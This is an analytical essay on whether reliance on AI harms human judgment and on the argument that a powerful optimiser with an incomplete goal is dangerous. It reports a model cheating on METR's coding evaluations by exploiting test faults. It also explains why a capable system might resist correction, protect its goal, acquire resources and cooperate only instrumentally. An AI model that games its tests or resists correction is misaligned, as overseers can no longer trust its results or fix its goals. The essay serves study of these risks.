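1. Calculation finds means to an end that someone has already set. Working out what matters in a situation, and which ends are worth pursuing, takes judgment. (Conceptual)
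2. People who rely on calculation for more and more tasks come to describe those tasks, and one another, in terms that suit calculation. (Empirical)
3. As a result they use their judgment less, and they get worse at it or stop noticing when a question calls for it. (Empirical)
4. AI brings calculation into activities where earlier machines had little to offer, such as conversation, teaching and care. (Empirical)
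5. A good human life includes judging for oneself what is worth doing, and getting the right answers from somewhere else does not fully replace this. (Evaluative)

Proponents of this argument conclude that widespread reliance on AI makes human lives worse in an important way, even when every system does exactly what its users want.

The fourth premise is the easiest to accept. The first is close to a definition, though it fits current AI imperfectly. If there is a continuum between calculation and judgment, as Müller and Cannon suspect, and AI systems are moving along it, then people who rely on them are handing over judgment as well as calculation. The conclusion could still follow, but it would depend more on the fifth premise.

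The fifth premise divides people who agree about all the facts, so no experiment can settle the disagreement. If a machine made every choice in a hospital and patients did better than before, someone who cares only about results would see no loss, while someone else would feel that the staff had lost part of what made their work worth doing. But even someone who cares only about results has some reason to want people to keep their judgment, since otherwise nobody could notice if the machine began to choose badly.

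Most of the dispute should therefore be about the second and third premises. Heidegger and Vallor assert them with examples, and Weizenbaum presents his prediction about machine therapy as a belief that others might not share.

The five premises don't require AI to have desires, or even functional goals. A printed league table of hospitals has no goals, yet a manager who looks at it every morning may come to think of good care as a high place in the table. Good advice may even harm her judgment more than bad advice, because a bad recommendation gives her a reason to stop and think, while after a long run of good ones she may conclude that she doesn't need to.

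### Why these writers deny that technology is neutral

Proponents of the flourishing argument think, for different reasons, that a hospital cannot avoid the harm just by using its software for good purposes. That would be enough if technology were merely neutral. People who call it neutral usually mean that a device can serve good or bad ends, and that the credit or blame belongs to whoever uses it.

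The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Leo XIV does not regard technology as evil in itself or as an enemy of humanity, but he argues that it is not neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who devise, fund, regulate and use it. On this view, a scheduling system will reflect the priorities of the firm that built it and the ministry that bought it. People with better priorities could build a better system, and the pope urges them to build for the common good.

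Heidegger would not have found this sufficient. He thought the trouble begins with a way of seeing that good and bad people share, so conscientious ministry officials might still see only a stock of beds. Marcuse's position lies between these two. He thought that the reasoning behind modern technology was a product of history, and that political change could produce a different kind of reasoning and more humane machines.

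Shakeri looks for the bias in the mathematics. One of his examples is *mean squared error*, the average of the squared gaps between a model's predictions and the actual outcomes. Engineers often train models to minimize it. Suppose half the patients with a certain complaint stay in hospital for two hours and the other half for ten. A prediction of two hours is exactly right for one half and eight hours off for the other, so the mean squared error is (0² + 8²) / 2 = 32. A prediction of six hours is four hours off for everybody, so the error is 4² = 16, the lowest possible for any single prediction. The model therefore predicts six hours, although no patient's stay is six hours long. Shakeri thinks this reflects a view of the world in which the average is what matters and individual differences are errors.

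He makes a similar point about fairness. Engineers who want a model to treat two groups equally can train it to do the following:

minimise L(θ) subject to d(G₁, G₂) ≤ ε

- L(θ) is the error of a model with adjustable numbers θ.
- d(G₁, G₂) is the gap between the model's results for the two groups, such as the difference in how long disabled and other patients wait.
- ε is the largest gap that the engineers will accept.

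Shakeri thinks such methods matter in practice and does not call them wrong. But he worries that they turn justice into a quantity to trade against accuracy, when respect for persons may not be measurable on the same scale as anything else. Although calculation can end a debate about goals, it can also start one, because using the formula requires someone to measure the gap. A hospital that had never done so might discover that it had been keeping disabled patients waiting longer.

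The second premise needs only the modest claim that a technology's design makes some ways of acting and thinking easier than others. This is difficult to deny. If a screen shows how many minutes each patient has waited but not how frightened they are, the staff will tend to talk about waiting times. The premise does not need the more ambitious claim that modern technology as a whole imposes one way of seeing on everyone, which is much harder to establish.

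Denying that technology is neutral does not require believing that AI has a will of its own. Shakeri insists that AI is equipment, like a hammer, and that a human being must make any decision with irreversible consequences. He considers the problem of giving AI the right values a pseudo-problem, because a calculator cannot care about anything. This goes too far, since one of his own examples is a triage program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients, which a program can do without caring about anything.

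### McCarthy's review of Weizenbaum

John McCarthy, who directed the AI laboratory at Stanford University, wrote a hostile review of *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. Weizenbaum replied by restating McCarthy's points and answering them one by one.

Part of the quarrel was about politics and manners. McCarthy attributed the book's views to "new left" ideology, and Weizenbaum compared this to calling an opponent a "commie". In a published exchange with McCarthy and Weizenbaum, Kuipers complained that the book's harsh accusations against AI researchers distracted from its more valuable points. Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist, was friendlier in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought that even readers who were not alarmed could use the book to sharpen their moral criteria.

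The serious disagreement between McCarthy and Weizenbaum is about whether there are tasks that people should do and computers should not. Both accepted that a computer should not do what no person should do, and both thought that psychotherapy is sometimes worth doing. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and that he could not see how a treatment that made patients regard themselves as objects could cure them in any reasonable sense.

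This reply is nearly true by definition. If "cure" includes a healthy view of oneself, a machine that damages that view cannot cure anyone, but whether machines do damage it is still open. Weizenbaum would do better to say that a patient might lose her symptoms but come away with a poorer idea of what a person is. Researchers could look for this by comparing patients who had seen a human therapist with those who had used a machine. If they found no difference, McCarthy would have the stronger argument about therapy.

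McCarthy also worried about who would apply Weizenbaum's moral principles. Weizenbaum had written that people who know who they are need not ask what they should do. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought applying it to particular cases would take a priesthood. Weizenbaum answered that he meant the opposite, that nobody needs experts to settle moral questions for them. That seems a fair reading of the sentence, but McCarthy's worry still applies once anyone tries to turn the book's conclusion into a rule. If therapy by machine is wrong, someone has to decide whether to forbid it to a patient who lives far from any therapist and would prefer the machine to nothing.

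The dispute came from a disagreement about knowledge. McCarthy challenged Weizenbaum to name a way to knowledge other than science. Weizenbaum asked how McCarthy knew that the man he called his father was his biological father, and how many of the important things he had done in life had rested on science. The father is a poor example, since a blood test could prove McCarthy wrong. The question about his life is better. A doctor can use science to estimate how likely an operation is to succeed, but not to determine whether three more months of life are worth the pain to a particular patient.

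McCarthy might answer that this is a matter of the patient's preferences and involves no knowledge. If he is right, judgment about ends means finding out what one wants, and people have less judgment to lose. They could still lose some, since finding out what one wants can be difficult, and a person who always accepted a machine's suggestion might never do it.

### Nostalgia and inevitability

Critics often accuse such writers of longing for a simpler past, which is a fairer charge against Heidegger than against Weizenbaum. The Memorial Address refers repeatedly to native soil and laments that people sit chained to radio and television and feel closer to them than to the fields around the farm. This language is especially uncomfortable coming from Heidegger, who joined the Nazi party in 1933 and was banned from teaching for six years after the war.

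Weizenbaum called the same charge against him "a cheap shot". He pointed out that human beings have always had technology and that nobody can reverse history. He wanted people to recognise what they lose through their commitment to technology and to look for ways to reduce the losses that are too great.

The critics have a point about evidence, though. The claim that calculation displaces judgment implies that there used to be more judgment, and Heidegger offers no measure of how thoughtful people were before radio. A farmer in 1755 may also have taken his ends as given and worried mainly about the harvest. Without a comparison, either over time or between people who rely on machines and people who don't, no one can know whether calculation has displaced anything.

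A related complaint is that the argument makes the outcome seem inevitable. Heidegger does say that the forces of technology have outgrown people's capacity for decision, and that no commission of statesmen or scientists can slow or direct the history of the atomic age. In the same speech, however, he says that people can use technical devices while remaining free enough to let go of them at any time. He calls this attitude *Gelassenheit*, or "releasement", and describes it as saying yes and no to technology at once. Reyburn's *The question concerning AI* quotes a similar passage from *The Question Concerning Technology*, where Heidegger looks for what can save people "here and now and in little things".

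Together, these passages suggest that people can change their attitude to technology even though they cannot control its course. This view offers little help to an institution, though it isn't fatalistic. A nurse can feel detached from the booking system and still be unable to stop using it, because the hospital threw out the paper records years ago. To keep the freedom to stop, the hospital would have to pay for it, for instance by training staff to run the department without the software.

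Later writers are less resigned. Rautenberg wants political action, and Vallor expects that people may rebel. She borrows from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who observed that cooking revived as a craft after the microwave oven arrived, because people valued cooking more once they had nearly lost it. Perhaps AI will lead to a similar revival of conversation or teaching. An essay in Boston Review (2024) criticises both those who accept AI and those who refuse it for treating it as fixed, and complains that few people try to imagine a different kind. This criticism also applies to Heidegger, who says little about how to design anything.

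### Medicine and knowledge

Another objection is that calculation serves some of the best human ends. It helps doctors find tumours and scientists understand the world. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has answered Weizenbaum in this way, and in Heidegger's day the Nobel laureates said much the same about science in general.

The main proponents of this argument accept that calculation is useful. Heidegger calls calculative thinking indispensable and says it would be foolish to attack technology blindly. Vallor wants AI to clean up pollution, study the climate and fill in tax forms, partly because this would leave people more energy for everything else. They object to letting calculation take over everything, so listing its benefits does not refute their argument.

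The benefits do affect how much the conclusion matters, though. Long waits in an emergency department are associated with a higher risk of death, and a person who is dead or in severe pain cannot reflect on anything. If a scheduling system saves many lives but makes managers somewhat less thoughtful, most people would accept the trade, and they would probably be right. The fifth premise is only that judging for oneself is part of a good life. Heidegger would need the stronger claim that it outweighs everything else to rank thoughtlessness as worse than a world war.

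But weighing such a trade takes judgment. Someone has to decide how much thoughtlessness is worth accepting to save a given number of lives, and no tumour-finding program can make that decision. A society that had lost the habit of asking such questions could keep collecting the benefits without noticing that it had made a trade.

### Whether anyone could test it

The objection scientists are most likely to raise is that nothing could count against Heidegger's thesis. He says that people today are in flight from thinking, and that they will deny this as part of the flight, so he can treat both agreement and disagreement as confirmation. This protects the argument from criticism, but it also means that people who don't already accept the thesis are given no reason to believe it.

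Shakeri's version has a similar problem. He knows that engineers can avoid the misleading six-hour average by using a model that predicts both clusters of patients. He calls such advances valuable, but says they only improve the calculation and leave its dominance unquestioned. He would presumably say the same of any better method. He openly presents his reading as an interpretation, not as a rival to statistical explanations of why AI systems fail. An interpretation can be useful if it helps an engineer notice an assumption, but it cannot serve as evidence that people's judgment is declining.

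The second and third premises are easier to check, because they are about what people do. Experiments on skill and reliance can test part of them. Researchers could test them more directly by following doctors and managers for some years after a hospital introduces an AI system, and recording how often they question a target, how good their reasons are, and whether they can still spot a patient for whom the target is wrong. If they did as well as similar staff at a hospital without the system, that would be strong evidence against the flourishing argument, at least for hospitals. A follower of Heidegger might reply that the staff only seemed to be reflecting, but would then have to explain how anyone could tell the difference.

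## Evidence on what reliance on AI does to human judgment

Researchers have begun to test what happens to people who let AI do their thinking. They have mostly measured skills, usually within about an hour of AI use. The flourishing argument is about judgment, so how much these results support it depends on how skills relate to judgment.

### Losing a skill and losing judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on their values. They give the example of people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS. These people can still decide where to go. By the same standard, a hospital manager would be disempowered if she could no longer tell from a walk round the ward that patients are frightened, but not if she could no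 longer draw up a rota by hand.

Many skills fall somewhere between these two. A doctor who can no longer find a growth in the bowel without software may still know what the examination is for, but she cannot tell when the software has missed a growth.

People can also keep an ability but stop bothering to use it. The third premise of the flourishing argument covers this case too, which a test of skill alone would not detect.

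### Practising with an AI that gives the answers

The most direct evidence of harm comes from people who are learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% worse on a later test, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students had tried to use the AI as a "crutch".

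In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in adults after 10 to 15 minutes of using AI. Their three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, included 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had been given the solutions to the fraction problems. The researchers removed the AI without warning before the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and since there was no penalty for a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results for those last three problems.

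| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which may have left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was again in the reading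 experiment.

The lower scores may partly reflect missed practice, since people without the AI had just worked through a series of fraction problems by themselves and many of the others had not. Skipping is more relevant to the flourishing argument because it concerns whether people try at all. But people who lose a useful tool may skip a problem out of irritation, especially when the task pays the same whatever they do. In the second experiment, the people without AI also lost a sidebar, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so they had less to miss. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

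Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning to use Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half of the participants had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average.

The paper also gives the difference as a *Cohen's d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary:

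d = (average without AI − average with AI) / standard deviation = 0.738

If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors helped people learn. Losing the ability to find errors would be a problem because people need it to check code that an AI has written.

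### Using AI without handing over the thinking

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group at work and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
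| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who had it write everything, and they learned much more. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to work, so a curious programmer may have asked more questions and would also have learned more from any method.

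The second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues had more participants but the same problem. In the AI group, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. The hints may not explain the better scores, because the 37 people who had the AI available but said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the people who never had it, although neither group had any help. People who turn down help are probably different to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

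A trial that randomly assigns people to a type of AI avoids this difficulty. Bastani and colleagues gave a third group of students a version of ChatGPT that offered hints and withheld the answers. KQED reports that these students solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI but did about as well on the test, which suggests that the hints prevented the harm without improving learning.

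Other evidence suggests that AI need not damage learning. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a study of 69 children and teenagers in which a code generator did not harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pattern across controlled experiments in which AI often improves people's performance while they are using it but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or reduced. It also reports that the result varies a good deal with the design of the interaction.

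Whether AI harms learning therefore depends on how people use it. But a design that protects learning helps only the people who use it, and most people in the second fractions experiment asked for the answers when they could use the AI as they liked.

### Doctors who already have the skill

A study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* examined whether doctors lose an ability they already have, which is different from never acquiring it. The doctors were endoscopists, who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without this software from before and after the doctors had begun using it in other colonoscopies.

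The usual measure of quality, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the data are compatible with either a small fall or a large one. In a model that also included the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to the software than before.

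In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that the endoscopy study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures, and treats its result as a signal that needs confirmation. The study compared results before and after the software was introduced, and something else may also have changed between the two periods. For example, doctors might have used the software for the patients they were most worried about, leaving fewer adenomas to find in the rest.

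*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For the experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

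The doctors in the earlier study were still using the software for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They mention an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance when the software was on. If the loss is only a habit of looking around less, doctors could presumably break that habit.

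This is plausible, but the Norwegian results are too imprecise to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall Budzyń and colleagues found. The less experienced doctors also had more practice by the last phase, which might have hidden a loss. The same doubt applies to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without the software did not decline.

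Doctors do not always lean on AI in diagnosis, which involves more reasoning than spotting polyps. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access would have done better by copying the model's answers, but perhaps they trusted their own reasoning too much or didn't know how to use the model well. Yet in another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model misled doctors even though they had training in AI. Doctors evidently ignore some correct advice from AI and follow some wrong advice, so access to AI does not simply replace their judgment.

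### What people notice about themselves

Surveys can cover ordinary work, which experiments rarely do. Shen and Tamkin mention a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which office workers and other knowledge workers reported less mental effort and less confidence when they used generative AI. The drop in effort is hard to interpret, because a hospital manager who no longer has to format a report may think less in total but more about the patients, and she would report less effort in that case as well as if she had stopped thinking about them.

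*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked software developers 26 questions about working with and without AI. With AI, they reported less deep focus and less control over the design of their code. They also said they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do, which is fairly close to the forgetting of purposes that the flourishing argument predicts. But they reported solving hard problems independently about as often with AI as without it.

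People may misjudge how AI affects their own abilities. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students who practised with AI in the Turkish trial, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. A developer who says she still solves hard problems by herself could be making the same mistake. A developer could also underestimate her ability, since losing focus may feel like losing ability.

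### Asking a chatbot what is right

Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring judgment about ends. They used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Researchers looked for three kinds of risk in chatbot conversations: that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would hand over moral judgments to the chatbot, and that the user would hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values. In severe cases of the second kind, a user might tell the chatbot that they trust only its ethical guidance. For each kind, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of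 those about software development.

These figures describe the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted value judgments. However, their method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, which a person who had lost the habit of judging for herself would be unlikely to do.

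The classification is also fairly rough. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but there were only four levels, so a "moderate" case that the model rated "severe" counted as close enough. The study also had no comparison group of people who take such questions to a friend or a priest. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to shout at her sister may be avoiding the question, or thinking about it harder than she would have alone.

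Users gave these riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. If people like having their judgments made for them, companies that train models on users' approval may unintentionally encourage it.

### From these studies to humanity as a whole

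The experiments studied particular groups over short periods, so their results cannot simply be extrapolated to the world's population. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* explains why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled studies can measure whether people are acquiring a skill, but not at the scale at which people now use AI. Usage records cover that scale but do not show what people have learned. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

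The small effects in these experiments would support a claim about humanity only if they lasted, accumulated, and extended from fractions and code to questions about what is worth doing. People and institutions would also have to fail to respond. A school that saw its test scores fall could switch to an AI that gives hints, and a hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without the software.

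It is easier to imagine people failing to respond when skills are lost slowly. Most of today's senior doctors learned to examine patients before they had AI, so a hospital's records could show good results until those doctors retired, even if its trainees were failing to develop the same ability.

Counting severe cases would not reveal the milder, more widespread change that the flourishing argument is mainly about. Almost everyone could become slightly less inclined to ask what their work was for without ever having a conversation that counted as severe. At the rates that Sharma and colleagues found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving a severe risk of distorted beliefs, which is many people but a tiny share of users.

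## The argument that a powerful optimiser with the wrong goal is dangerous

The optimiser argument would still matter if relying on AI did people's judgment no harm at all. It goes roughly as follows.

1. A system can be extremely good at reaching goals without having good goals.
2. People who give a system a goal will often leave out something they value.
3. The harder a system pursues an incomplete goal, the more it sacrifices whatever the goal leaves out.
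4. Almost whatever its goal, a capable system has reason to keep running, keep its goal and gather resources, so it will tend to resist correction.
5. A powerful enough system would succeed, and the result would be a catastrophe for humanity.

There is much better evidence for the second and third steps than for the last two.

### Intelligence and final goals

The argument's first step is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applies it to *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the decimals of pi.

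Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, and in this sense the thesis is hard to deny. If a programmer replaces U(o) with −U(o) in the formula for expected utility, the same program will search for the worst outcome as skilfully as it searched for the best before.

Someone might object that a truly intelligent being would recognise what is good and therefore want it. Bostrom answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, a system could plan superbly even if it lacked whatever faculty makes a fully rational being care about morality. Müller and Cannon reply that a system with only this kind of intelligence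 might be unable to threaten humanity.

The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't show which goals AI systems are likely to have. Bostrom accepts that engineers might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he thinks one whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build. He wrote this before companies trained models on enormous amounts of human writing, and his claim is less obvious now.

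### King Midas and the missing term

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares an incomplete goal to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Midas got exactly what he asked for and starved, because his wish made no exception for food.

A small calculation shows why a better optimiser can make this worse. Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of nursing time to divide each day. It spends *a* hours on moving patients through the emergency department and *b* hours on looking after patients on the wards. The true value of a division is:

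V = ln(a) + ln(b), with a + b = 100

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly, so each extra hour in one place adds less value than the one before. Going from 1 hour to 2 adds as much value as going from 40 to 80. But the managers reward their AI system only for *a*.

| Hours in the emergency department (a), which is also the system's reward | Hours on the wards (b) | True value |
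|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

A weak optimiser that never got past 90 hours would do limited damage. A stronger one that moved from 99 to 99.9 hours would increase its reward by less than 1% but halve the true value. As *b* approaches zero, the true value falls without limit.

The system could also look good at first. If the hospital started with 10 hours in the emergency department and 90 on the wards, the true value would rise from 6.80 to 7.82 as the system moved nurses to the emergency department, and would fall only after the hours were split evenly. Managers who tested the system for a few weeks might see nothing wrong. Similarly, staff in New Zealand's hospitals gamed the waiting-time target more after it had brought real improvements.

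Leaving something out of the reward is worse here than giving it too little weight. If the reward were 0.9 × ln(a) + 0.1 × ln(b), it would be highest at a 90/10 division. A stronger optimiser would get closer to that division but would not go past it, so the true value would stay near 6.80.

### When an incomplete goal becomes disastrous

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person values. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but a constraint limits which combinations are possible, as the 100 hours do in the hospital example. A robot is given a *proxy*, a substitute goal that depends on only some of the attributes. It then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy until it reaches its maximum, or indefinitely if it has none.

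Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy.

The lowest possible level may still be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. For any level of utility *u*, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to *u* or below if:

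- the set of states where C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is *compact* for every *u*, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad
- at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, if each attribute contributes separately to utility, with diminishing returns, and uses up the limited resources at a rate that never becomes negligible. The result does not depend on the robot's algorithm or on which attributes the person puts in the proxy.

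The second condition can easily fail. If a law reserved ten nursing hours for the wards, the hospital's value could not drop below 6.80, from 7.82. The damage would also have a limit if people could do without the missing attribute. With square roots in place of logarithms, the value would fall from 14.1 with an even split to 10 with no nurses on the wards, a loss of less than a third. So the theorem is most worrying for things that people cannot do without and that nothing else protects.

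Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy. Overall utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

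### Models that exploit their tests

Real AI systems do exploit incomplete measures. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need rather than how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

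METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
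|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

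The task writers wanted the model to solve the problems, but the tests could only check for signs that it had. A capable model found ways to produce those signs without solving the problems. This supports the claim that even specialists who expect cheating and look for it leave things out of the goals they set. It is weaker evidence that better optimisers always cheat more, because it concerns one model, and METR thinks the prompts and task wording can also affect how often models cheat. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

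The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues fit the pattern in the hospital calculation more closely, since models exploited the checker's errors more as training went on. But a stronger checker reduced this exploitation, so engineers can improve the measure as well as the optimiser.

The argument about incomplete measures requires only that training and testing can reward the wrong behaviour. It does not depend on whether the models have goals of their own, which neither finding settles.

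### Correcting the goal in time

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem pursues one goal forever, and nobody interferes. They also examine what happens without these assumptions.

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything its goal leaves out. If ward care stays the same, any improvement in the emergency department is a real improvement. But the designers would have to protect many things they had not thought to list.

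Another remedy is to keep updating the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define how much a person currently cares about an attribute as its *sensitivity*:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

The numerator is the extra utility from a little more of the attribute, and the denominator is how much of the limited resources that uses up. In the hospital, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b, so the place with fewer nurses matters more. If the managers reward the system for staffing that place, and switch the reward when the balance changes, they will keep the division close to 50/50 without ever needing a complete goal.

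This works if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in its reward, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. People must also still be able to change the goal or stop the system, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the system must not interfere.

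### Why a system might resist correction

Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why it would. The AI researcher Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI will have certain tendencies, or "drives", unless its designers deliberately counteract them. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He identifies five things that would help an agent with almost any final goal:

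- staying in existence, so that it can keep working toward the goal
- keeping its present final goal, since a future version with another goal would work toward something else
- becoming more intelligent, so that it makes better decisions
- improving its technology, so that it gets more from what it has
- acquiring resources, such as energy, materials and computing power.

For example, if managers decided to reward the hospital's system for patients' recovery instead of short waits, the system could predict that waits would get longer. Its current goal would then give it a reason to prevent the change. Its good behaviour up to then would be little reassurance, because it might have cooperated only while that helped it achieve its goal.

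A modest goal would not necessarily solve this. Bostrom considers a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check raises the probability of success a little, so a system that maximises expected utility will keep checking unless doing so has a downside or there is something better to do.

Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent might change its goal to win others' trust, or not bother to learn something that an expert could tell it. Gathering resources may take more effort than it is worth, especially if powerful rivals already control them. His most alarming conclusions are about a superintelligence without serious rivals, which could gather resources with very little effort.

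### Whether most goals lead to the same means

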